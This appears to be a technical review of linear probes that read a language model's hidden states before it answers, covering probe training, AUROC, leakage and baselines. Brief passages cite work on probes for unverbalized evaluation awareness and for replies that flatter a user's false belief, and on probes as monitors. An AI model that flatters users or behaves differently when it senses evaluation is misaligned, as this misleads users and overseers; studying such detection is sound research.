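# Linear probes on a language model's hidden states before it generates: what they predict and what that shows about the model's knowledge

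## Hidden states, linear probes and the question they are used to answer

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it turns input into output. Training the probe does not change the network. Researchers often apply probes to a language model's activations after it has processed a prompt but before it has produced any of its reply. These probes can often predict, better than chance, whether the answer will be correct or whether the model will refuse to give one. Their predictions are sometimes more accurate than those based on the model's stated confidence.

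The conclusion that a model knows something it does not state in its answer combines several claims, and a successful probe establishes only the weakest of them. Knowing what happens inside a model between the prompt and the first word of the answer helps explain why.

### From a prompt to the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The first step in processing a prompt is to split it into tokens. English tokens mostly coincide with words, but a twelve-word German title by Einstein makes 27 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "so long and thanks for", "all" gets a high probability and "of" a low one. To generate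 text, the software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model on the longer sequence. The model answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" is appended, to "Darwin".

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that consist of a stack of layers with the same design. The model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of *d* numbers. The vectors then pass up through the layers, of which there may be 12, 96 or more, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) note in the previous year's draft of the same textbook. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings information from other positions in the text into each vector, and a feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither step overwrites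 the vector. Each adds its result to what was already there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of interpretability research. Leaving aside some rescaling:

state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + feedforward output

A *hidden state* is the vector that a layer outputs for one token position. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. A 20-token prompt therefore produces 20 hidden states at each layer, 560 in all, before the model writes anything. Through attention in these models, each hidden state can draw only on tokens up to and including its own.

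To predict the next token, the model takes the last layer's hidden state at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix. The result is one score for each token in the vocabulary, about 152,000 of them in Qwen3-1.7B. These scores are the *logits*. A function with the name softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

p(k) = exp(u(k)) / Σ exp(u(j))

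Here u(k) is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary. Each logit is a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state, with one set of weights per token.

### Where to read the state

A language model responds to a prompt in two phases, which *Beyond tokens* (2026), a paper on communication between models, calls prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the entire prompt in a single parallel pass, which yields the first output token. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, adding each to the input for the next. A researcher who wants to examine the model before it answers can run prefill, save the hidden states and stop there. Each layer has a *pre-generation state*, which is its hidden state at the last prompt position.

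*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives three reasons for probing the last position of the prompt. First, attention runs from left to right, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt. Second, the answer starts there, since the final-layer state at that position is one matrix multiplication away from the logits of the first answer token. Third, the model has not yet written anything that could influence that state. Once it has written part of an answer, its states reflect that part, and a probe on them mixes the information the model had before answering with the answer it has already begun.

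I would not lean too hard on the first two reasons would be one way to put it, but the qualifications are specific.

The hidden state at the last prompt token can draw on the whole prompt but does not necessarily retain all of it. The model also carries forward stored results from every other position in the prompt, which attention can read when the model generates later tokens. Only the last layer's state is close to the logits, and a probe may read any layer. In chat models, the last token of the prompt is usually a formatting marker that opens the model's turn, not a word of the question.

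Probing studies read hidden states at different moments, which is easy to miss because they all describe predicting correctness from them. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reads the states after the question and before any output. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes probes on states over the prompt and the first 16 to 128 tokens of the reply, including a test on replies in which the model has begun to reason but has not yet stated an answer. In *LUMOS* (2026), the model processes a question together with a correct or incorrect answer, and the probe reads the state after the answer, at the last token of the pair.

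Of these, only the reading before any output is pre-generation. A probe applied in the middle of the reasoning can use the steps the model has already written, and if those steps are muddled, a person reading them might also foresee the wrong answer. A probe applied after the answer is closer to marking than to forecasting, because it classifies a given answer as right or wrong, and that answer need not be the one the model would have produced. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), on multiple-choice questions, includes a borderline case, with probes at the positions of the individual options inside the prompt. No output exists at that point, but the state at option B cannot reflect options C and D.

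### The linear probe

A linear probe takes a hidden state *h* and computes a weighted sum of its entries:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, choosing the weights *w* and the offset *b* so that states with the label get high scores and states without it get low ones. For a correctness probe, the label is whether the model's answer to the question turned out to be right. The weights define one direction in the *d*-dimensional space of hidden states, and the score measures how far a state lies along it. The score has the same form as a logit, so a probe is in effect an extra logit that the researcher adds for a property instead of a token.

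The usual reference for the method is *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer of image classifiers to predict the image's category, and compared these probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. The other common name, "diagnostic classifiers", goes back to Hupkes and colleagues, who studied language. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points to two earlier studies, by Köhn (2015) and by Gupta and colleagues (2015), that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

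Alain and Bengio point out that a layer can only preserve or lose the information about the input that it receives from the layer below. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the image file as raw code. The printout contains more information, but only the picture is useful to someone who needs to recognize the danger and run. A linear probe measures this kind of usability. For a fixed model, the hidden state before generation is a function of the prompt, so in the strict sense it contains no information that the prompt lacks. A probe can only find what the model has computed from the prompt and represented in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

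Those early probes predicted properties of the input, such as whether a picture shows a lion. The probes at issue here predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, which depends on the question, the model and the facts. A correctness probe that works may therefore be detecting something like the model's uncertainty, the difficulty of the question, or merely its topic.

The natural alternative to a probe is the model's *self-report*, which is text the model generates about itself, such as a stated confidence, an explanation or its written reasoning. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model generates as ordinary tokens before its final answer, so the pre-generation state comes before all of it. *Steering* is an intervention in which the researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the hidden states during generation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.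 That direction can be the probe's weights or, as Barez and colleagues describe, the difference between the average states for two behaviours.

### One trivia question and six claims

One question in the set that Kazei wrote for small models asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The correct answer is Rod Steiger. Suppose a correctness probe reads the model's hidden state before generation and predicts a 20% chance of a correct answer. The model then answers "Paul Newman" and, when the user asks how sure it is, replies that it is 95% sure. The probe's low estimate fit the outcome, while the model's stated confidence was far too high. This result could suggest at least six claims about the model, each of which needs its own evidence.

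The most modest claim is that failure is *decodable* from the hidden state. One case can't establish even this, since a probe that gave every question 20% would have done just as well here. The probe has to beat chance across many questions that were not in its training data. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

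A probe that passes that test may still be picking up only what the prompt reveals. Someone who has never used a small model might guess, from the topic and date alone, that it will get a question about a 1968 film award wrong. Kazei asks whether such probes detect the model's state or properties of the question. To show that a probe finds more than the prompt reveals, a researcher has to compare it with a prompt baseline, which predicts the same label from the prompt, or from features such as its length and dates, without using the hidden state. Because the hidden state is itself a function of the prompt, a probe that beats one baseline might not beat a better one.

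The example of 20% against 95% does not show that the probe finds more than the model's self-report contains. If this model writes 95% when it is wrong and 99% when it is right, its self-report is overconfident but still separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The two predictors therefore have to be compared on the same set of questions. Even a probe that beats the self-report may not beat the prompt baseline. If the model writes 95% after every answer, a crude rule based on the length of the question might predict errors better than the self-report without detecting any uncertainty inside the model.

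The model outputs probabilities as well as words. Suppose it gave "Paul" a probability of 0.31 as its first token and "Rod" 0.29. Anyone who saw those numbers would know, without training a probe, that the two were almost equally likely. The claim that the hidden state holds more than the output probabilities show therefore needs a comparison with predictors that use those probabilities. This comparison is demanding because the model computes the first token's probabilities directly from the final-layer state at the same position the probe reads.

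None of this shows whether the model uses the signal. Belinkov points out that researchers train the model and the probe in separate steps, so the probe's success leaves open whether the model uses the same information. Barez and colleagues mention that the information could be left over from earlier processing and never used by later layers. In the trivia case, the state might reflect how rare the names in the question are without that information affecting whether the model answers or declines. To show that the model uses the signal, one has to intervene, for instance by steering along the probe's direction or removing that direction from the state, and see whether the answers change. Evidence that the model uses the signal can be in tension with the claim about output probabilities, because a signal that helps determine the answer may well affect those probabilities.

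The most ambitious claim is that the model *represents* or *knows* that it will fail. Even a signal that the model uses might only be a trace of unfamiliar names that makes a hedged answer more likely. Whether such a trace is about the model's own chances of being right depends on philosophical criteria for representation and knowledge, and a probe's high score on unseen questions does not settle whether the trace meets those criteria.

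## Training a probe and scoring it with AUROC

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) documents every step of training a probe on pre-generation hidden states and testing it on unseen tasks. The model is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers. The prompts are 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark. The probe is trained to predict whether the model's first attempt at each task will pass the task's tests.

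### From prompts to a test score

The researcher first collects a set of prompts that includes both successes and failures for the model, since training a probe requires examples of each. Qwen3-4B solved 178 of the 444 tasks, or 40%. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues likewise chose question sets of medium difficulty for their models, and they avoided multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess would count as a success.

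The model then processes each prompt, and the software stores the hidden state at the last position for each layer being studied. Di Cicco stored layers 29 to 36. The model writes its answer only after this step, and the answer is labeled 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Running the model takes far more computing time than training the probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed about 160 hours on graphics processors, mostly to collect hidden states, but could train a probe on 10,000 stored states in under three minutes on an ordinary processor.

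Di Cicco trains the probe on a random 80% of the tasks, about 355, and tests it on the other 20%. The separate test is essential because each hidden state has 2,560 entries. With only 355 examples, some weighted sum of those entries will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels were random. Success on the training data is therefore not evidence that the probe can predict the labels of new tasks.

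Every step that is fitted to data must be fitted on the training part alone. This includes standardisation, which subtracts each entry's mean and divides by its standard deviation so that entries with large values do not dominate. Computing the means from the full dataset would leak information about the test tasks into training. The rule also applies to principal component analysis, which replaces the entries with fewer combinations that capture most of their variation. Di Cicco keeps enough combinations to cover 95% of the variance, while Kazei always keeps 16.

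The researcher can then fit the probe, but must still choose some settings, above all which layer to use. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, also choose among the last few token positions of the prompt. All these choices require data outside the test set. Di Cicco uses *nested cross-validation*, which divides the training tasks into five parts. For every combination of eight layers and five penalty strengths, the procedure trains a probe on four parts and scores it on the fifth, rotating until each part has been used once for scoring. Di Cicco then refits the probe with the best combination on all the training tasks and scores it once on the test tasks. Repeating the whole procedure with 50 random splits gives an average AUROC of 0.881.

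Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who have far more data, use a simpler method. They choose the layer using 10,000 trivia questions that they leave out of the later evaluation.

### Two formulas for the weights

Di Cicco's probe is a *logistic regression*. It converts the weighted sum s = w·h + b into a probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Training looks for the weights *w* and offset *b* that make the following quantity as small as possible:

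−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + (λ/2) Σ wₖ²

The first sum runs over the training examples, with y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure. It is large when the probe gave low probabilities to the outcomes that occurred. The second sum is the *L2 penalty*, which grows as the weights get larger. Without it, if a probe could separate the training examples perfectly, training would keep increasing its weights indefinitely, because larger weights move its probabilities closer to 0 and 1. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many papers report its inverse, C = 1/λ, because common software uses that form. Di Cicco's search most often selected C = 0.001, the strongest of the five penalties it tried.

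The other common formula needs no search. The *difference-of-means* direction runs from the average state before a wrong answer, μ₀, to the average state before a correct one, μ₁:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖

Here m is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of *w*. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use this version, whose score is a position along a line rather than a probability.

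The two formulas differ in how they treat variation within each group. In a state with just two entries, the first might average 2 higher before correct answers, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group, and the second 1 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Difference-of-means gives the first entry twice the weight of the second, so the score is mostly noise, and the AUROC is about 0.57 if the entries are independent and normally distributed within each group. Logistic regression can learn to rely almost entirely on the second entry and reach about 0.92. Standardising the entries first would fix the problem for difference-of-means in this example, but not where several entries share the same noise.

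In Kazei's data, on 549 questions that Qwen3-1.7B either refused or answered wrongly, the difference of means and logistic regression gave directions 63 degrees apart in the last layer. The states before wrong answers varied widely along the difference-of-means direction, and the logistic direction separated individual questions better.

Neither formula is best on every task. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on data unlike the training data. Logistic regression recognised high-stakes conversations with an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.737 for difference-of-means, with scores averaged over the whole conversation. Difference-of-means did best at recognising replies that flatter the user's false belief, with an AUROC of 0.879 when the state was read at the end of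 the reply. In both tests, the probes classified existing text rather than forecasting an answer.

Difference-of-means needs little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 questions, and a probe trained on 2,560 matched one trained on all 48,540.

### Why the probe is usually linear

Researchers could replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, usually a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which can combine entries in more complicated ways. Suppose a model fails on old film questions and recent music questions but gets recent film and old music right. Its hidden state has one entry for film versus music and another for old versus recent. No weighted sum of those two entries separates the failures from the successes, because failure depends on the combination of topic and date. An MLP can learn which combinations fail and predict the failures perfectly. Its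 success would show that the state contains the topic and the date, but the step from those to a prediction of failure would have happened in the probe. If a linear probe succeeds, less of the computation can have happened in the probe.

An expressive probe can also memorise. Belinkov describes a test by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on real labels and on random labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising. They called the difference in performance *selectivity*. It tended to be high for linear probes and low for non-linear ones, so part of a non-linear probe's accuracy may come from memorisation.

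Belinkov also reports an opposing argument from Pimentel and colleagues, that the most complex probe best estimates how much information a state holds.

Researchers who want to know what the model has already computed have reason to keep the probe simple. If they only want good forecasts, they can use whichever probe forecasts best.

A more expressive probe often doesn't predict better. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared linear and MLP probes on hidden states from before generation. On coding tasks with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and the MLP 0.56. On mathematics with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, at its highest reasoning setting, the MLP did better, with 0.76 against 0.64 for the linear probe. The second result shows that a low AUROC from a linear probe does not prove the signal is absent.

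### AUROC as a ranking probability

To calculate an AUROC by hand, one compares every positive example with every negative one:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (positives × negatives)

Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three questions that the model goes on to answer correctly, and 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 to three that it gets wrong. That makes nine pairs:

| | Wrong, 0.8 | Wrong, 0.3 | Wrong, 0.2 |
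|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.9 | right order | right order | right order |
| Correct, 0.7 | reversed | right order | right order |
| Correct, 0.4 | reversed | right order | right order |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the scores carry information but tend to put pairs in the wrong order.

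AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives that score above each possible threshold against the share of negatives that do. The area under it equals the ranking probability.

### What the number leaves out

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but anyone who uses a probe to make decisions has to pick one. In the example, the probe has an AUROC of 0.78. It classifies four of the six questions correctly with a threshold of 0.5 and five with a threshold of 0.35.

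AUROC also doesn't measure *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Dividing all six scores by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, even though a question that had a 90% predicted chance of success now has a 9% chance. A common way to measure calibration is to sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight.

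Confidence scores can become better calibrated while getting worse at ranking. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) found this in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* for scores based on the probabilities of the tokens a model writes. Using reasoning models and also prompting them to reason step by step cut calibration error by about 21% but lowered AUROC by about 12%.

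Base rates matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts lead to a behaviour that a monitor should catch. A threshold that catches 80% of them finds 16. If it also flags 10% of the other 980 prompts, it adds 98 false alarms, and only 14% of all alarms are real. With 500 prompts of each kind, the AUROC could be identical, but the same two rates would give 400 real alarms and 50 false ones, so 89% would be real.

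For rare behaviours, *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve instead of AUROC. This curve plots the share of alarms that are real (precision) against the share of cases caught (recall). A useless predictor scores about the base rate on this measure, so the paper shows that rate beside each result.

A single AUROC doesn't show whether a predictor ranks questions well within each topic or only separates easy topics from hard ones. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of geography and film questions, and a model gets 90% of the geography questions and 10% of the film questions right. A predictor that recognises only the topic has an AUROC of 0.90 over the whole set but 0.5 within each topic. Amit and colleagues draw a similar distinction between ranking parts of answers across a whole dataset and ranking them within a single answer.

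### How a score comes out wrong

Small test sets can produce high scores by luck. With 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, a probe with no information will usually score between 0.39 and 0.61. A *bootstrap* interval shows this uncertainty. The researcher draws a new test set from the old one at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the AUROC. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the researcher reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

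Some ± ranges don't reflect how much a probe's score could change on a fresh set of tasks. Di Cicco reports an AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008, a 95% interval for the average over 50 splits. All the splits use the same 444 tasks, so the interval leaves out most of that uncertainty. A standard approximation for 178 passes and 266 failures gives about ± 0.035. Kazei notes that the reported ranges over 30 random subsamples do not measure the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

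A researcher who tries many probes on the test data and reports the best one will tend to overstate its AUROC, because the top score is partly luck. If 29 layers gave independent results on those 100 questions, the best of 29 useless probes would score about 0.62 on average. The real inflation is smaller, though not zero, because neighbouring layers have similar states. Kazei reports the peak over 29 layers and warns that margins within a couple of percentage points of zero carry this bias. The choice of layer hardly matters in Di Cicco's data, where all eight layers score between 0.873 and 0.878 in cross-validation.

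The same problem arises with many probes and many benchmarks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes that predict whether a model will output a particular marker. Just before the model's reasoning, one probe scored 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median over four benchmarks was 0.485, slightly below chance. The best probe overall had a median of 0.661.

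*Leakage* occurs when related items end up on both sides of the split. It is especially severe for pre-generation states because all answers sampled for a question share the same state. If a researcher samples five answers to each question and splits the answers at random, the same hidden state will often appear on both sides, and the probe can score well by memorizing questions. Di Cicco uses one attempt per task to prevent this, and Bajwa and Poesio keep matched pairs together when they choose a layer. Paraphrases of a question also need to stay on the same side.

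Labels can be wrong too. Unit tests settle whether code passes, but for free-form answers researchers often rely on word overlap with a reference answer or on a language model as judge. If errors are random and the two classes are equally large, Amit and colleagues show that the expected loss is

loss in AUROC = share of wrong labels × (2 × AUROC − 1)

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect probe scores an AUROC of 0.90, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.75 scores 0.70, and a probe at 0.5 still scores 0.5. Random label errors therefore make good probes look worse and shrink the differences between them.

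If a grader's errors are correlated with the scores being tested, the measured AUROC can be too high or too low. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight ways of scoring uncertainty against seven automatic graders. Answer length affected several of the uncertainty scores and several of the graders based on word overlap or text similarity. Under those graders, answer length alone was a competitive predictor of errors, but it came last under language-model judges, which agreed better with people. These uncertainty scores come from finished answers, but a pre-generation probe that detects how long the answer will be could benefit in the same way.

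The choice of grader can change how detectors compare. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.55 between hallucination detectors' AUROCs under a word-overlap grader and their AUROCs under a language-model judge. According to *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), detectors built on language models look better than they are when the test labels also come from a language model.

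Kazei's setup calls for some caution because Qwen3-1.7B grades its own answers. Kazei compared Qwen's labels for all 784 questions with those of a stronger model that had web search. Agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the stronger model graded more strictly.

### The ceiling set by sampling

Even a perfect probe with perfect labels may have an AUROC below 1. Software can generate text by always taking the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding or temperature zero. At higher temperatures, it draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The hidden state before generation is the same in both runs, so no predictor that works before generation can tell them apart, however much information it has about the model.

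He and Jiralerspong sample four answers to each prompt. A predictor that uses only the prompt has to give all four the same score, while a probe that uses the answers can score each one separately. Comparing the two AUROCs as if they measured the same skill would be unfair to the prompt-only predictor.

The best that any pre-generation predictor can do is rank questions by their true success rates. If question i has success rate pᵢ, the expected ceiling for a large sample is

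ceiling = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ (1 − pⱼ) r(i, j) / [ Σᵢ pᵢ × Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ) ]

where r(i, j) is 1 if pᵢ is higher than pⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a third of the questions have a success rate of 90%, a third 50% and a third 10%. The ceiling is then 0.86. If every question had a success rate of 50%, it would be 0.5.

The example also shows why AUROC rises when researchers drop questions the model gets right only some of the time. Without the 50% group, the ceiling rises from 0.86 to 0.90, although the predictor has not improved. Keeping only questions that the model always or never gets right can raise the ceiling to 1. Such a test may help find a direction, but its AUROC does not measure performance on ordinary questions.

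One remedy is to predict the success rate. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimate it as the fraction of correct answers in K samples, with K = 50 for smaller models and K = 5 for GPT-OSS-20B. At a true rate of 50%, the estimate's typical error is about 7 percentage points with 50 samples and 22 with five. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) uses such fractions as labels to train an accuracy predictor. Logistic regression can use them too, since y in its formula can take any value between 0 and 1.

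Another remedy is greedy decoding, used by Kazei and by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. It removes the ceiling in principle, but greedy outcomes may still be hard to predict with a probe. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Lugoloobi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 for greedy answers and 0.76 for the majority vote of five sampled answers, and suggest that greedy labels are less noisy. But for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC is 0.68 for greedy answers and 0.85 for the majority vote, so noise cannot be the whole explanation.

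### What to look for beside an AUROC

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, a study of hallucination detectors that mostly read states over a response, apply extra checks to any AUROC above 0.85. They calculate a bootstrap interval, repeat the test with shuffled labels, which should bring the score down to about 0.5, and compare the result with a predictor that sees only text. A reader of a pre-generation study should be able to find:

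- the layer and token position of the state, and confirmation that the model had not yet written anything
- the number of positive and negative test examples, and any cases the researchers left out
- the data on which they chose the layer and other settings
- how they kept related questions on the same side of the split
- who or what graded the answers, and how often a second grader agreed
- the temperature and the number of answers per question
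- an interval that reflects the choice of test questions
- the score of a prompt baseline on the same questions
- for a probe meant for use as a monitor, the false alarms at a stated threshold and a realistic base rate

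## Whether the probe finds more than the prompt gives away

A simple argument seems to rule this out. The pre-generation state is a function of the prompt, so it cannot contain anything about the coming answer that the prompt lacks. The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, makes the point exact:

I(state; label) ≤ I(prompt; label)

Here I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With greedy decoding and a consistent grader, the prompt determines whether the model's answer will be graded correct, so it contains all the information about that label and no probe could find more.

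### Information that a limited reader can use

The inequality concerns a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate what that leaves out with an encrypted message. Enough computation would recover the original text, so the message and the text have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict. In practice, nobody can predict much from the message until someone decrypts it. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that a reader is able to use:

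H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ p(y) for any predictor in V that receives X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

In these formulas, p(y) is the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average for predictors in V that ignore X. The difference is the *usable information*, or V-information. V-information equals the mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, and measures what a linear probe could extract if V contains only logistic regressions.

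The earlier example of a model that fails on old film questions and recent music questions shows how computation can increase usable information. Suppose the four combinations of topic and date are equally common, and the state in an early layer has one entry for topic and one for date. No weighted sum of these entries does better than predicting a 50% chance of failure for every question, so the information usable by a linear probe is zero. If a later layer adds an entry that is 1 for the failing combinations and 0 for the others, the usable information rises to one bit, the most that a yes-or-no label allows, even though the mutual information is one bit in both layers.

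Xu and colleagues say that usable information violates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, disagrees with that wording because the computation creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

Anyone who claims that a probe finds more than the prompt gives away has to specify who is reading the prompt. Someone who only counts words will learn less from a trivia question than someone who knows which film stars are famous. Someone with a copy of the model could run it on the prompt and get the same hidden state that the probe uses, so the comparison is informative only with readers who don't have access to the model. The better those readers are, the harder it is for the probe to outperform them.

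### When the topic does the work

In the earlier example of a model that gets 90% of geography questions and 10% of film questions right, a probe that recognises only the topic does well overall. Counting pairs shows why. With 100 questions on each topic, there are 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, which make 10,000 pairs:

- 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs of a correct geography answer and a wrong film answer, in the right order
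- 90 × 10 + 10 × 90 = 1,800 pairs within one topic, all ties
- 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a correct film answer and a wrong geography answer, in the wrong order

Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90. Within either topic, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC there is 0.50. Testing on new questions about the same two topics would not reveal the problem, because the topic predicts success on those too.

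Suppose a second probe still ranks every geography question above every film question, but also ranks the questions within each topic with an AUROC of 0.70. Its overall AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.70, or about 0.94. The probe can tell fairly well which film questions the model will get right, yet ranking within topics adds less than 0.04 to the overall score. So a probe that only narrowly beats a good prompt baseline can still have a strong signal within topics.

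Real datasets have this structure. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, examined ParaRel, a collection of factual questions in 31 domains, such as people's fields of work. In many domains Llama-3-8B got either most of the questions right or most of them wrong, partly because of poor labelling. ParaRel accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a predictor can learn that questions about fields of work tend to produce errors. Accuracy can also depend on the form of the question. In Mintaka, another dataset in the study, the model got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of questions with numerical answers.

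Seo and colleagues tested how well Llama's errors can be predicted from the question alone. They passed each question to sBERT, a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on the output. On ParaRel, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.826. The same kind of classifier trained on Llama's own hidden state, before it answered, reached 0.888. When Seo and colleagues trained the classifiers on 15 domains and tested them on the other 16, the scores fell to 0.576 with sBERT and 0.703 with Llama's hidden state. These classifiers were three-layer networks, so a linear probe might score differently.

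Seo and colleagues subtract one AUROC from the other and treat the difference, 0.06 in the first case and 0.13 in the second, as a measure of the model's self-awareness. The film and geography arithmetic shows why this is unreliable. When the topic is a strong predictor, a signal within topics can have little effect on the overall AUROC, so the gap could double without any change in that signal. On Explain, their dataset of open-ended questions, the gap instead shrank from 0.15 to 0.07. Still, the hidden-state classifier scores 0.70 on unfamiliar domains, where the question encoder is close to chance, so it uses information that sBERT did not supply.

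### Controls on the probe and on the prompt

The simplest control, shuffling the labels, exposes faults in the procedure such as leakage. It cannot detect a confound such as topic, because shuffling also breaks the link between topic and label. A probe that relies only on topic therefore falls to chance on shuffled labels and passes the control.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a more demanding version, from which the idea of selectivity comes. Its probes predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. In the *control task*, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs.

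A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer perceptron scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The perceptron's accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had computed the parts of speech, since the perceptron could have scored nearly as well by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

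The method needs adapting for correctness probes because each question usually occurs only once, so a probe can't learn a random label for each question and apply it to test questions. The random labels have to be assigned to groups instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) groups hidden states by their position in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from the reasoning will help when researchers insert it into another run, and states from early positions help more often. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and a second shuffles the real labels within each position. On average, the real probes' AUROC was 0.28 higher than the second control's with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher with Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes detected more than position.

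Those states come from the middle of the reasoning, but the second control would work equally well on states from before generation, with the labels shuffled within each topic. Geography and film would keep their totals of 90 and 10, so the topic-only probe would still score 0.90 on the shuffled labels and its selectivity would be zero.

Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.5% on a control task with random tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random tags are easier to learn from a hidden state that clearly identifies each word, so the control task score depends on the state as well as the probe.

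Prompt baselines give a predictor the prompt without the hidden state. The crudest uses only the prompt's length. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual text classifier, TF-IDF. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. A word's number is higher the more often it occurs in the prompt, and lower the more prompts contain it. Logistic regression then learns one weight per word. The classifier has the same form as a linear probe, with these numbers in place of the entries of the hidden state.

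Such a classifier can learn that "Oscar" and "1968" predict failure. But it cannot use words that were absent from the training data, and it may do badly if it has to learn several thousand words from a few hundred examples. *Represented but misread* (2026) therefore compares its probes, which detect who wrote a text, with four baselines. Two are classifiers on sequences of characters and of words, and a third uses 14 surface statistics such as sentence length. The fourth is a probe on the average of the tokens' input vectors before the first layer, so the main probes' advantage over it measures how much the layers contributed. Kazei likewise treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats a text classifier.

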